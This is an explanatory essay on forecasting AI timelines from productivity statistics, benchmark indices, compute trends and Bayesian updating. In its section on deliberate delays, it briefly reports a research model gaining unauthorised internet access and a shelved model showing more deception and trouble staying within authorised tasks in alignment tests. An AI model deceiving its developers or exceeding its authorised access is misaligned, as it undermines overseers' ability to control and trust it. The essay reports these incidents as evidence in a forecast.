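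Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. It moves 10 of them to reorganising the business around AI, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity falls 10%, which leaves out the value of what those 10 workers are building. Two years later they return to their old work, everyone is 20% more productive, and output is 120. Measured productivity has risen by a third from its low point, which overstates the 20% gain. On a graph, the dip and the later rise look like a J.

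The Danish finding that tasks change before earnings do fits the early part of the J-curve. But the J-curve is a risky argument for someone with short timelines, because they can use it to explain away almost any disappointing figure. US productivity has not dipped since 2022. If hidden investment is large and growing, true growth must be higher than the official 2.1%, and a strong rise should follow. A forecaster who relies on the J-curve should state now within how many years they expect that rise.

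### More code, but not much more software

Programming is the occupation where AI has had the most effect, so it should give an early idea of whether faster work turns into more output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

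This is a good result for AI, but developers told to double their number of changes can also do so by splitting their work into smaller pieces. A low reversal rate would not reveal this, because developers have little reason to reverse small, harmless changes.

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared AI's effects on coding, software releases and downloads, in work that MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but it raised releases of finished software by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. In the most extreme case, developers were doing more than twice as much coding for each release. National output statistics measure what customers buy, so code that never becomes a product people want adds almost nothing to them.

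The gap is good evidence for Narayanan's argument that coding was never the main bottleneck. It is weaker evidence about progress inside an AI company, because the company can benefit from its experiments without anyone downloading them.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a set of tests for whether an economy is heading for explosive growth, because a single productivity figure can't show this. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he defined the singularity as a point after which computing and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply. If it is near, productivity growth and capital's share of income should be rising, and computers and software should make up a growing share of capital. Some of these measures were moving in the predicted direction, but Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

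The tests depend on how easily firms can replace labour with computing, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, firms spend a growing share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper. When it is below 1, they still need people for the rest of the work, so labour takes a growing share and holds growth back. In a simplified version of the model:

computing's share ÷ labour's share ∝ (computing per worker)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ)

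Computing's contribution to growth at any moment is its share of income times its growth rate. In the table, the share starts at 1% and computing per worker grows by 50% a year (both figures are invented). That is a continuously compounded rate of about 40.5%, so computing initially contributes about 0.4 percentage points.

| σ | Contribution now | After 3 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
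|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 points | 0.1 points | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
| 1.25 | 0.4 points | 0.5 points | 0.9 points | 2.0 points |
| 2 | 0.4 points | 0.7 points | 2.9 points | 14.9 points |

After twenty years, the bottom row shows explosive economic growth and the middle row only a boom, but after three years they differ by just 0.2 points, the size of the Bureau's March revision. Tests of this kind are therefore good at confirming that a singularity has begun but poor at giving early warning.

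The productivity test still fails on recent data, since growth of 2.1% is no faster than the average for the current business cycle. The test for computing's share of capital looks more favourable, because the supply of AI chips has been tripling every year, though from a small base. The model also assumes that σ stays the same. An AI that could do a whole job rather than parts of it would raise σ, and past statistics can't show that in advance.

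### How much "no large effect yet" should move a forecast

Most people with short timelines did not predict that AI would have a large effect on employment or productivity by now, so the absence of one is not strong evidence against their view. Todd, for example, thought in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, but wrote that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". Most other forecasters also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

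Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI by the end of 2029. The table shows how several readings would change that figure, using invented but fairly typical probabilities. Each row starts from 25%.

| Reading | Chance if the milestone comes by the end of 2029 | Chance if it comes later | Likelihood ratio | 25% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No large effect on jobs or output by the end of 2026 | 90% | 98% | 0.92 | 23% |
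| Productivity growth below 2% in both 2027 and 2028 | 30% | 50% | 0.6 | 17% |
| The gap for exposed young workers closes by the end of 2028, while AI use keeps rising | 10% | 25% | 0.4 | 12% |
| Experienced workers' employment in the most exposed jobs falls 10% by the end of 2028, without a recession | 20% | 4% | 5 | 63% |
| Productivity growth above 4% in both 2027 and 2028, without a recession beforehand | 15% | 2% | 7.5 | 71% |

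Today's unremarkable figures move the forecast by only two points. Forecasters shouldn't apply that ratio again with every monthly jobs report, because each report mostly repeats the last one. People who predicted mass unemployment by 2026 should change their views much more, at least about jobs.

The shortfall among young workers calls for similar caution as evidence for short timelines. AI can replace some of what a junior employee does without being close to matching top experts, so a forecaster with long timelines could have expected the gap too. It would be much harder to explain with long timelines if firms began to dismiss experienced people in the same occupations. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* tracks employment by age and exposure to AI, so these dismissals could show up there well before they affected the national unemployment rate.

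Unemployment above 10% with no recession and no rise in productivity growth would surprise almost everyone. If AI were replacing that many people, the remaining workers should be producing much more per hour. Anyone who saw those figures should check the data, then look for a cause other than AI, before changing their timeline in either direction.

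## What new models and large training runs show about the pace of progress

New AI models give forecasters evidence sooner than employment figures do, but forecasters disagree about what the recent models show. Some think progress is speeding up because AI now helps build its successors. Others think the pace has hardly changed since late 2024 and that some models arrive a little early. A third group expects a slowdown because companies have relied on a few quick sources of improvement that must run out.

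A single strong release fits the first two views about equally well and does not rule out the third. It is more useful when a forecaster compares it with an earlier prediction, but that comparison requires a scale that covers both old and new models.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI can compare models tested on different benchmarks by using other models, tested on several of them, to link the benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes a version with 41 benchmarks. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which lists detecting rapid accelerations among the method's uses.

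Examiners face the same problem when students sit different papers, and the ECI borrows their standard formula. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives it as:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three together using only benchmark scores, not release dates or training compute.

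Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. Because the scale's zero is arbitrary, a model at 174 is not "3% better" than one at 169.

The table applies the formula to two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. The first three rows are Epoch AI's examples, and the last two extend its curves to this autumn's scores.

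| ECI | WeirdML (α = 0.08) | ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 169 | 87% | 99.3% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

A gain of five points can correspond to an increase of 24 percentage points on one test and 10 on another, but it corresponds to almost no increase on a test that models have nearly mastered.

The forum post *General capability* objects that the size of a point depends on modelling assumptions, just as the IQ step from 85 to 100 need not equal the step from 115 to 130. This is a fair objection to claims about acceleration, because stretching the top of the scale could make steady progress look faster. Converting points to months helps somewhat, since it compares new progress with how long models used to take to gain the same number of points. But a point near 170 may still be harder or easier to gain than one near 150.

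### Reading a release in four steps

Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without "reasoning". Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. A forecaster can compare a new release with that trend.

1. Find what the trend predicted for the release date, using data from before the release.
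2. Subtract the prediction from the model's score.
3. Divide the gap by the yearly rate and multiply by 12, which gives the lead in months.
4. Watch the next few releases to see whether the lead disappears, stays the same or grows.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it set a record of 174. The trend Epoch AI had fitted to data from 1 September predicted 167.9 for that day, so the model was about 6 points, or 5 months, ahead.

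The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The new record is 5 points higher, a gain that would take about 4.3 months at the trend rate of 14 points a year. It came about two months after OpenAI released Astra in early September.

That looks like a doubling of the pace, though the figures are imprecise. Epoch AI is 99% confident that Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which scored about three points lower. This implies a standard error of roughly 1.3 points for the difference. If the same error applies to the difference between Fable 5.2 and Astra, the true gap is probably between 3 and 7 points, or 2.5 to 6 months.

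Scores also change after release. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra first scored 166 and Fable 5.1 scored 164. Later figures put them at 169 and 166. Epoch AI changed its statistical method in November, but that moved scores by only about a point on average, so new benchmark results probably explain much of the rise. If current scores are two or three points higher than those used for the September trend, Fable 5.2's lead over the trend shrinks to about three months.

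Even at face value, the score could have occurred without any acceleration. The 90% prediction interval for 9 November ran from 164.4 to 173.9, so 174 is at its upper edge. Bogaart and colleagues call the result notable but "just one data point".

The measured pace also depends on the starting point. The best score rose by 19 points a year from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Fable 5.2, but by about 27 points a year when measured from Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Records come in jumps, so progress will always look fast over a short window that ends on a jump.

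The fourth step has to wait for more models. Here are the best scores to expect in May 2027 on three explanations of Fable 5.2:

| Explanation | Best score in May 2027 | Effect on a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| It arrived early on the old trend | 175 | None |
| It was a one-off jump, and the old pace resumes | 181 | About five months earlier |
| Progress now runs at twice the old pace | 188 | Half the remaining wait |

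OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index in November, as Hong noted. This makes it less likely that Fable 5.2 was a fluke, but it does not show whether progress made a one-time jump or is now following a faster trend.

### Three ways to spend more computing power

A scaling run trains a model with much more compute than earlier models used, to test whether the past relation between compute and ability still holds at the new size. If it does, companies can keep improving their models by adding compute. Otherwise, they need new ideas.

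Companies can use extra compute in three ways, each of which will probably reach its limits at a different time. The first is pretraining, which teaches a model to predict a huge body of text. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model then practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The third is letting the finished model think for longer or make several attempts when it answers a question.

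In April 2026, Epoch AI tested eight possible curves for AI progress by how well each predicted later results. On three of its four measures, the best fit used one straight line for reasoning models and another for other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. But companies had expanded both reinforcement learning and the compute models use when answering within the same few months, so the trend cannot show which mattered more.

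Some pairs of models in Epoch AI's data isolate the causes better.

| Comparison | Main change | ECI gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) to GPT-4.5 | Larger pretraining | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning, with longer reasoning | 6.6 |
| o3 to o3-pro | More compute at answer time | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.2 Pro | The same | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4 Pro | The same | 2.1 |
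| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5 Pro | The same | 3.0 |

These comparisons are rough because the interval around a single score is often five or six points wide. Still, both kinds of training brought large gains in early 2025. The extra gain from the Pro versions has also grown, perhaps because stronger models benefit more from longer reasoning.

#### Pretraining

The newest evidence, though indirect, suggests that larger pretraining still improves models. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 7 points above the previous leader on a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis (2026). Among models whose size is public, accuracy on that test rises with size, so Fable 5 may be larger than Anthropic's earlier public models. Latent Space describes GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model from Stargate, its huge data-centre project. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning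 and alignment, but does not say how much each contributed.

#### Reinforcement learning

Rapid gains from reinforcement learning may have come from a very low starting point. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's compute, and that amount grows tenfold a year (both figures are invented) while the company's total compute grows 2.5-fold. Reinforcement learning's share then quadruples every year, from 1% to 4%, 16% and 64%. The 2.5-fold figure is about the rate at which worldwide additions of AI computing capacity have grown since 2024, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

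Reinforcement learning's share of compute cannot quadruple again. Once that share stops rising, the compute used for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute, so a tenfold increase takes two and a half years instead of one. If each tenfold increase brings the same gain, improvement from this source falls to 40% of its former pace.

The arithmetic is sound, but the date of the slowdown depends on numbers that companies keep private. In early 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic indicated that they could keep scaling at their current rate for only another year or two, which would put the slowdown between early 2026 and early 2027. OpenAI started earlier, so it should reach the limit first. Yet its best score rose by 15 to 18 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, depending on which Astra score is used. Either the limit is further off or something else, such as larger pretraining,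 has offset the slowdown.

#### Compute at answer time

A company pays for a better training run once, but longer thinking adds to the cost of every task. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task to get the top score on a different index, by Artificial Analysis. It produced almost four times as much text as the median model. If most of the recent gains came from spending more on each answer, they would slow once customers refused to pay more.

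Not all of the gains came from using more compute per task. On a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Astra did better in about half the time, so it must have improved in some other way, although time is an imperfect measure of compute. Comparing each new model with the last one at the same cost per task would show how much of a record improvement is affordable in ordinary use.

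### How earlier readings have held up

Since early 2025, people have read new models as proof of both stagnation and explosive progress. The index showed much steadier progress than either reading suggests. For GPT-4.5, the table uses the slower trend of models without reasoning.

| Model | Released | ECI | Trend for that date | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 135.6 | 4 months |
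| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | None |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | 1 month |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | Under 1 month |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166, later 169 | 165.4 | Under 1 month, later 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 | 5 months |

Epoch AI fitted its lines to data that included the first four models, so only the last two rows test a real prediction.

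GPT-4.5 was slightly ahead of its own trend, but it disappointed because OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released two months earlier, already scored five points higher. Some people concluded that larger pretraining had stopped working, but that conclusion looks too strong after the larger models of 2026.

GPT-5 scored almost exactly on the trend. The disappointment it caused was fair evidence against the fastest scenarios, but progress had not stalled. The best score rose another 12 points over the next ten months, slightly faster than the trend.

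Claude Mythos Preview produced the opposite reaction in April 2026. On Anthropic's own version of the index, it was about eight points above Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out two months before. Eight points had previously taken about six months. Anthropic calculated how much its trend had steepened and got two very different answers:

- With the break placed at Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.9 times.
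- With the break placed at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.3 times.

The second estimate is based almost entirely on one model and has proved inaccurate. It implied that Anthropic's best model would score near 200 on the company's scale by November. METR's assessment, which used seven more months of data, supports the first estimate, as it also found a pace of about 29 points a year.

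The cause of Anthropic's speed-up is still unclear. In a November 2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that progress in OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it. Progress in Anthropic's models did not speed up in this way until late 2025. Reinforcement learning may therefore have sped up each company's progress once, at different times, in which case AI's help with research need not explain Anthropic's speed-up.

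Epoch AI's scores fit this account. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in early 2024 to Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and by about 25 points a year from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5.2. A late start would explain one increase in pace, but not a second. If the pace rises again, AI's help with research becomes the better explanation, and if it falls back, the better explanation is the limit on reinforcement learning.

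Progress may also have jumped once and then continued at a faster pace. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a one-off jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old pace fitted the data quite well. After a year, this would differ by only about four points from METR's estimate of 1.9 times the old pace with no jump, which is less than the gap between Fable 5.2 and Astra.

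The autumn releases also show that a model can set a record average without beating the best score in every field. When GPT-6 Astra took the lead in September, Lee's separate scores for it were 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. Someone forecasting an Automated Coder should have given that record little weight, because the best software score had not risen.

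### Why released models are a biased sample

Outsiders see only the models that companies choose to release, on the dates they choose. If a company finishes two models three months apart and releases them together, a graph of capabilities by release date shows a sudden jump, even though progress inside the company was more gradual. Delays, including those for safety reasons, make progress appear to stall when it hasn't.

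Stronger internal models add to the problem. METR's graph of Anthropic's progress included some of these models, and dprkay noticed that two had the same dates as public models but scores that differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points, which is only about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace. dprkay thinks each pair is two versions of the same underlying model, so the comparison is weak evidence of how far ahead the company's best system was.

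Safeguards can lower the benchmark scores of a model's public version. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 passed about 8% of the tasks in the Artificial Analysis index to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. If Opus hypothetically scored 20 percentage points lower on those tasks than Fable 5 would have, Fable 5's overall score would be about 1.6 percentage points too low. Claude Mythos 5 was not public, so independent testers could not check how it performed without these safeguards.

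Tuning to benchmarks can make progress look faster than it is, because developers train hardest on the kinds of task that tests measure. In April, the only measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration used WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies had not focused on that kind of task. However, WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest acceleration could have gone unnoticed. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that the model was no better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes and had an advantage only on hard, complex or long tasks. A model can therefore set a record on hard tests while most users notice little change.

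When strong models score near the top of a test, they look more alike than they are. Besides nearly completing ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, according to OpenAI. None of these tests can measure how much better its successor is. Epoch AI therefore leaves a model out of the index unless at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, so the index needs a steady supply of harder tests.

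Errors in a test can also create a false ceiling. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 43% for part of FrontierMath's first version. A perfect model would have scored about 57% on that part, and a forecaster who didn't know about the errors could have mistaken the plateau for a limit on AI. Epoch AI rescales scores when it knows the error rate, but the rate is often unknown. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October, verified one, judged three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

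## What evidence would point to longer timelines

Most forecasters who revised their dates in the autumn of 2026 moved them earlier. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, followed the same news but still has a median of 2040 for full automation. Patel (2026) interviewed him and Kokotajlo on 27 November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion (runaway progress that produces AI more competent than any human expert) before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

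### Erdil's reasons

They disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, better AI gets more research out of a fixed stock of chips and data, that research produces still better AI, and the cycle repeats until perhaps ten years of progress fit into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that the cycle would run that far. This view is compatible with METR's finding that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, because an early speed-up doesn't show how long the cycle would last.

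An explosion in software progress might stall because, as Davidson also worries, some improvements help only in large training runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a handful of such improvements may account for much of the measured gain in software efficiency. But it also argues that some earlier studies underestimated how fast software improves, and correcting that makes an explosion more likely.

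New ideas also get harder to find. An AI researcher told Wiblin that some work that took a year during a PhD a decade ago would now take an afternoon, partly thanks to shared code. Yet the field's overall pace stayed roughly constant. This is an imperfect guide to the effects of automation, because those tools improved gradually and the problems had time to get harder alongside them. A sudden gain from automation could outpace the growing difficulty for a while.

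Erdil's date requires present trends to weaken or the rest of the economy to lag far behind AI research. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, describes a deliberately conservative model. If compute and algorithms keep improving at their current rates, the model's median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032.

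In July, Wiblin listed five pieces of evidence from the year for shorter timelines and one for longer ones, AI's poor performance at messy real-world work. Andon Labs had put AI models in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager hired two baristas and arranged an electricity supply, but it also ordered 120 eggs that the café had no way to cook. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Many cafés with human managers fail too, and newer models may do better. If both businesses were still losing money in late 2027 while run by that year's best models, that would be modest evidence for longer timelines.

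In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil predicted that AI would be able to do literally everything a remote worker does in about 2045. Full automation sounds at least as demanding, so his forecast has probably shifted by five years or more.

His current forecast could move later just because time passes. If we treat an intelligence explosion as the same thing as full automation, his 20% by the end of 2028 implies a chance of about 10% a year, and reaching 50% by mid-2040 then requires only about 4% a year. So if 2028 ends without an explosion and the 4% rate continues, the median moves from mid-2040 to late 2045.

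### What each of them expects in 2027

Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. According to Patel, Kokotajlo also expects superintelligence that year. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the online store, and control robots to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

These are bold predictions for someone with a median of 2040. They show that Erdil's view doesn't depend on AI staying bad at unfamiliar games or physical work, unlike the views of some people who look for missing abilities. But a superintelligence could presumably do both, so success at them would do little to show which of the two views is right.

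The table shows how the results might change the mind of someone who now thinks the two men are equally likely to be right. Kokotajlo's 55% for automated research is an interpretation of "slightly more likely than not", and the other probabilities are invented.

| Result by the end of 2027 | Chance if Kokotajlo is right | Chance if Erdil is right | Probability that Kokotajlo is right, starting from 50% |
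|---|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | 55% | 5% | 92% |
| It does not | 45% | 95% | 32% |
| AI can beat any game on Steam | 90% | 75% | 55% |
| It cannot | 10% | 25% | 29% |

If Erdil's prediction about games failed, that would still support his side of the argument, because the failure would be even more surprising on Kokotajlo's view. It would also give Erdil a reason to lengthen his own forecast.

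### Five observations that should lengthen a forecast

The thresholds below are rough judgements. Each describes a result that would be hard to explain if AI were about to automate its own development.

| Observation | Rough threshold |
|---|---|
| The best models fall below the trend | No model scores above 178 on the ECI by November 2027 |
| Research uplift levels off | In two separate trials, the newest models make researchers less than 2x as fast as year-old models do |
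| Compute limits experiments | Measured uplift doubles, but models improve no faster than they do now for a year |
| Capital falls short | The four largest technology spenders raise their combined capital spending by less than 20% in 2027 |
| Power falls short | A quarter of the data-centre capacity due in 2027 is more than six months late |

#### The trend in abilities

The ECI threshold is 164.4, the bottom of the range that Epoch AI's trend gave for 9 November 2026, plus 14 points for a year's growth. Several companies will release new models during that year, and all of those models would have to score below the threshold to point to longer timelines.

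A winter without a higher score would not be evidence for longer timelines, because Claude Fable 5.2 came about five months ahead of the trend, which does not reach 174 until April 2027. For METR's time horizon, comparable evidence would be a result of about 90 hours in November 2027 on similar tasks. The horizon would grow from 27 hours to about 90 by then if the doubling time returned to seven months, and to about 270 at the current rate.

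#### Uplift and experiments

METR's trial on a fixed research task found a 1.8x speed-up between models released four months apart. At that rate, models released a year apart would differ by almost 6x, so a difference below 2x would be a sharp slowdown.

The share of research that AI leads is a less useful measure. Narayanan, commenting in September on Anthropic's chart of that share, argued that people would keep doing the hard-to-specify work that connects the tasks they hand to AI. AI could then do every defined task without a sudden change in the pace of research. He also worried that researchers using similar models would have increasingly similar ideas. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled is evidence against his view in the short run, but it doesn't show what happens as the share approaches 100%.

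Wiblin thinks that if compute becomes the limit, a company might replace all its staff with AI and only double its research speed, though he also considers a 10-fold or 20-fold increase possible. He infers from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview that the company already regards compute as a much more important input than staff.

#### Money, chips and power

Spending has not fallen short so far. For 2026, Amazon plans capital spending of about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* put the four companies' 2025 spending at about $410 billion, so the 2026 plans, which total up to $740 billion, would be a rise of about 80%.

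It is unclear who will pay for the next rise in AI investment. In July, Wiblin put the industry's AI investment for 2026 at about $600 billion and estimated that the data centres would need to bring in about that much revenue every year, because chips have a limited lifespan. OpenAI and Anthropic together now have annualised revenue of about $131 billion, though the data centres have other customers too. The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more cash than their businesses generated.

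Chip production may be a firmer limit. AI compute has been tripling every year, but Wiblin says the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only 20% a year. Part of the difference has come from chips and memory that would otherwise have gone into phones, computers and games consoles. Suppose AI uses a fifth of advanced chip production today and doubles its use every year (both figures are invented). With production growing by 20% a year, AI's share rises from 20% to 33%, 56% and 93% over three years. After that, the number of chips for AI can grow only as fast as production, and any faster growth in compute has to come from better chips. Wiblin expects this constraint by 2030 and thinks progress would probably slow if AI hadn't automated its own research by then.

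Power shortages are harder to see from outside, because companies announce data centres long before they connect them to power. Chips stored until electricity is available count as capital spending but can't be used for research. Companies can therefore meet their spending targets while usable compute falls behind.

A shortfall in compute would affect long forecasts much more than short ones. If compute supplies half of AI progress and its growth drops from 3x to about 1.7x a year, which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale, total progress slows to three-quarters of its old speed. That delays a milestone one year away by four months and one ten years away by more than three years. The AI Futures Project made the related point, in reply to a reader, that evidence for longer timelines also tends to make a forecast less certain, because compute and the research workforce will be growing more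 slowly in later years.

### Delays that people choose

A company can stop a training run or keep a finished model to itself, and a government can order it to do either. Slowdowns with these causes are not evidence about what is technically feasible.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In August, OpenAI had also announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. Even if all progress at OpenAI had stopped for those roughly 25 days, it would have lost only about one point on the ECI at the usual rate, so the pauses could explain a shortfall of one point but not five.

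OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) reports that it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, with more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. On a graph of public releases, OpenAI seems to make no progress between early September and November, although it had a newer, unreleased model.

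Still, the reason for withholding a model can matter. An Automated Coder has to work without human engineers, and no company would want to rely on one that ignored instructions. In August, Halstead suggested that alignment could become the bottleneck for that milestone. One shelved model, with a successor a month or two later, is very weak evidence of this. If several companies kept building more capable models that they could not trust to work alone, that would be a good reason to expect the Automated Coder later.

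A plateau is not a reason to lengthen a forecast if models have nearly mastered the test, as with the plateau in METR's public series between May and November.

The AI Futures Project now forecasts what will happen if work goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no allowance for deliberate delays. Its earlier documents implied that the dates allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays, but its forecasters had hardly thought about these, and some had assumed the dates excluded them. They decided that a forecast of what is feasible would be more informative than one that also guessed how likely various slowdowns were.

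Separating the two questions makes sense because they need different kinds of evidence. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that politics and the economy increasingly shape how AI develops, and that they are much harder to predict than its abilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes another conditional forecast. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, "absent any slowing down". He also wants a pause, and if he got one and no such superintelligence appeared that year, his forecast would not have been wrong.

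Anyone planning for the actual date has to combine the answers to the two questions. Suppose a forecaster thinks a major slowdown is 30% likely, and gives a milestone a 60% chance by the end of 2028 without one and a 20% chance with one. The overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%.

### The longer forecast of December 2025

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind *AI 2027*. The new model predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one, largely because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up AI research before that point. The group had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began.

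The assumed speed-up from AI affects every year until a milestone arrives. If the milestone would take nine years without any speed-up, lowering the average speed-up from 2x to 1.2x delays it by three years, from 4.5 years away to 7.5.

The forecasters' views changed less than the model's forecast. Lifland had never fully trusted the old model, which predicted a slightly harder coding milestone for December 2028, and had set his own median at 2030 to allow for unforeseen obstacles.

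Eleven months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic contradicted the cautious assumption that had been a major reason for the longer forecast, and the forecasting group moved its dates earlier again.

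## How far a single development should move a forecast

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later, then moved them earlier in April, August and November 2026. Other people read the same evidence in November and changed their forecasts much less. Bayes' rule doesn't determine which likelihood ratio is right, but it does limit how a forecast can sensibly change over time.

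### Why the absence of a result has to count too

Suppose a forecaster gives short timelines a 40% chance, or odds of 2 to 3. They are waiting to see whether AI agents will outperform human researchers on a month-long project by the end of next year. They give this a 60% chance if timelines are short and a 10% chance otherwise.

- If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 6. The odds become 12 to 3, and the forecast rises to 80%.
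- If it does not happen, the two chances are 40% and 90%, a ratio of 0.44. The forecast falls to about 23%.

The overall chance of the event is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 30%. The forecaster's average forecast after learning whether it happened is therefore 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 22.9%, or 40%, the same as the starting forecast. This rule, called conservation of expected evidence, holds for any set of probabilities.

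A forecaster who updates only on success breaks the rule. Suppose they give a success a 30% chance and would go to 80% after one but stay at 40% otherwise. Their expected forecast is then 52%, which contradicts the 40% they give now. It therefore helps to ask how far a failure would lower a forecast before deciding how far a success would raise it.

The direction of the next change can still be predictable. In a 2023 essay on predictable updating about AI risk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. They will almost certainly become more confident, but only by one percentage point, and there is a 1% chance that their confidence will fall to zero. Similarly, the forecaster above should think it 70% likely that they will lower their forecast.

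Carlsmith also notes that nobody should think there is more than a 1 in *x* chance that their probability will rise *x*-fold. A sceptic who gives an Automated Coder a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 should be at least 90% sure that their estimate will never reach 50%. If they think there is a 30% chance of seeing a result that would raise it to 50%, their estimate should already be at least 15%.

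Carlsmith found this kind of mistake in his own work. He had put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these implied a risk of only about 8% once such AI existed, and he realised he would be far more worried than that if he saw it.

Researchers can ask forecasters how future results would change their forecasts. METR (2025) reported experts' and superforecasters' answers for the probability of a threefold acceleration in AI progress. If AI did better than human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the median probability would rise to 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters. Better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would change their forecasts little, because many already expected models to master it by 2027.

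### Repeated revisions in one direction

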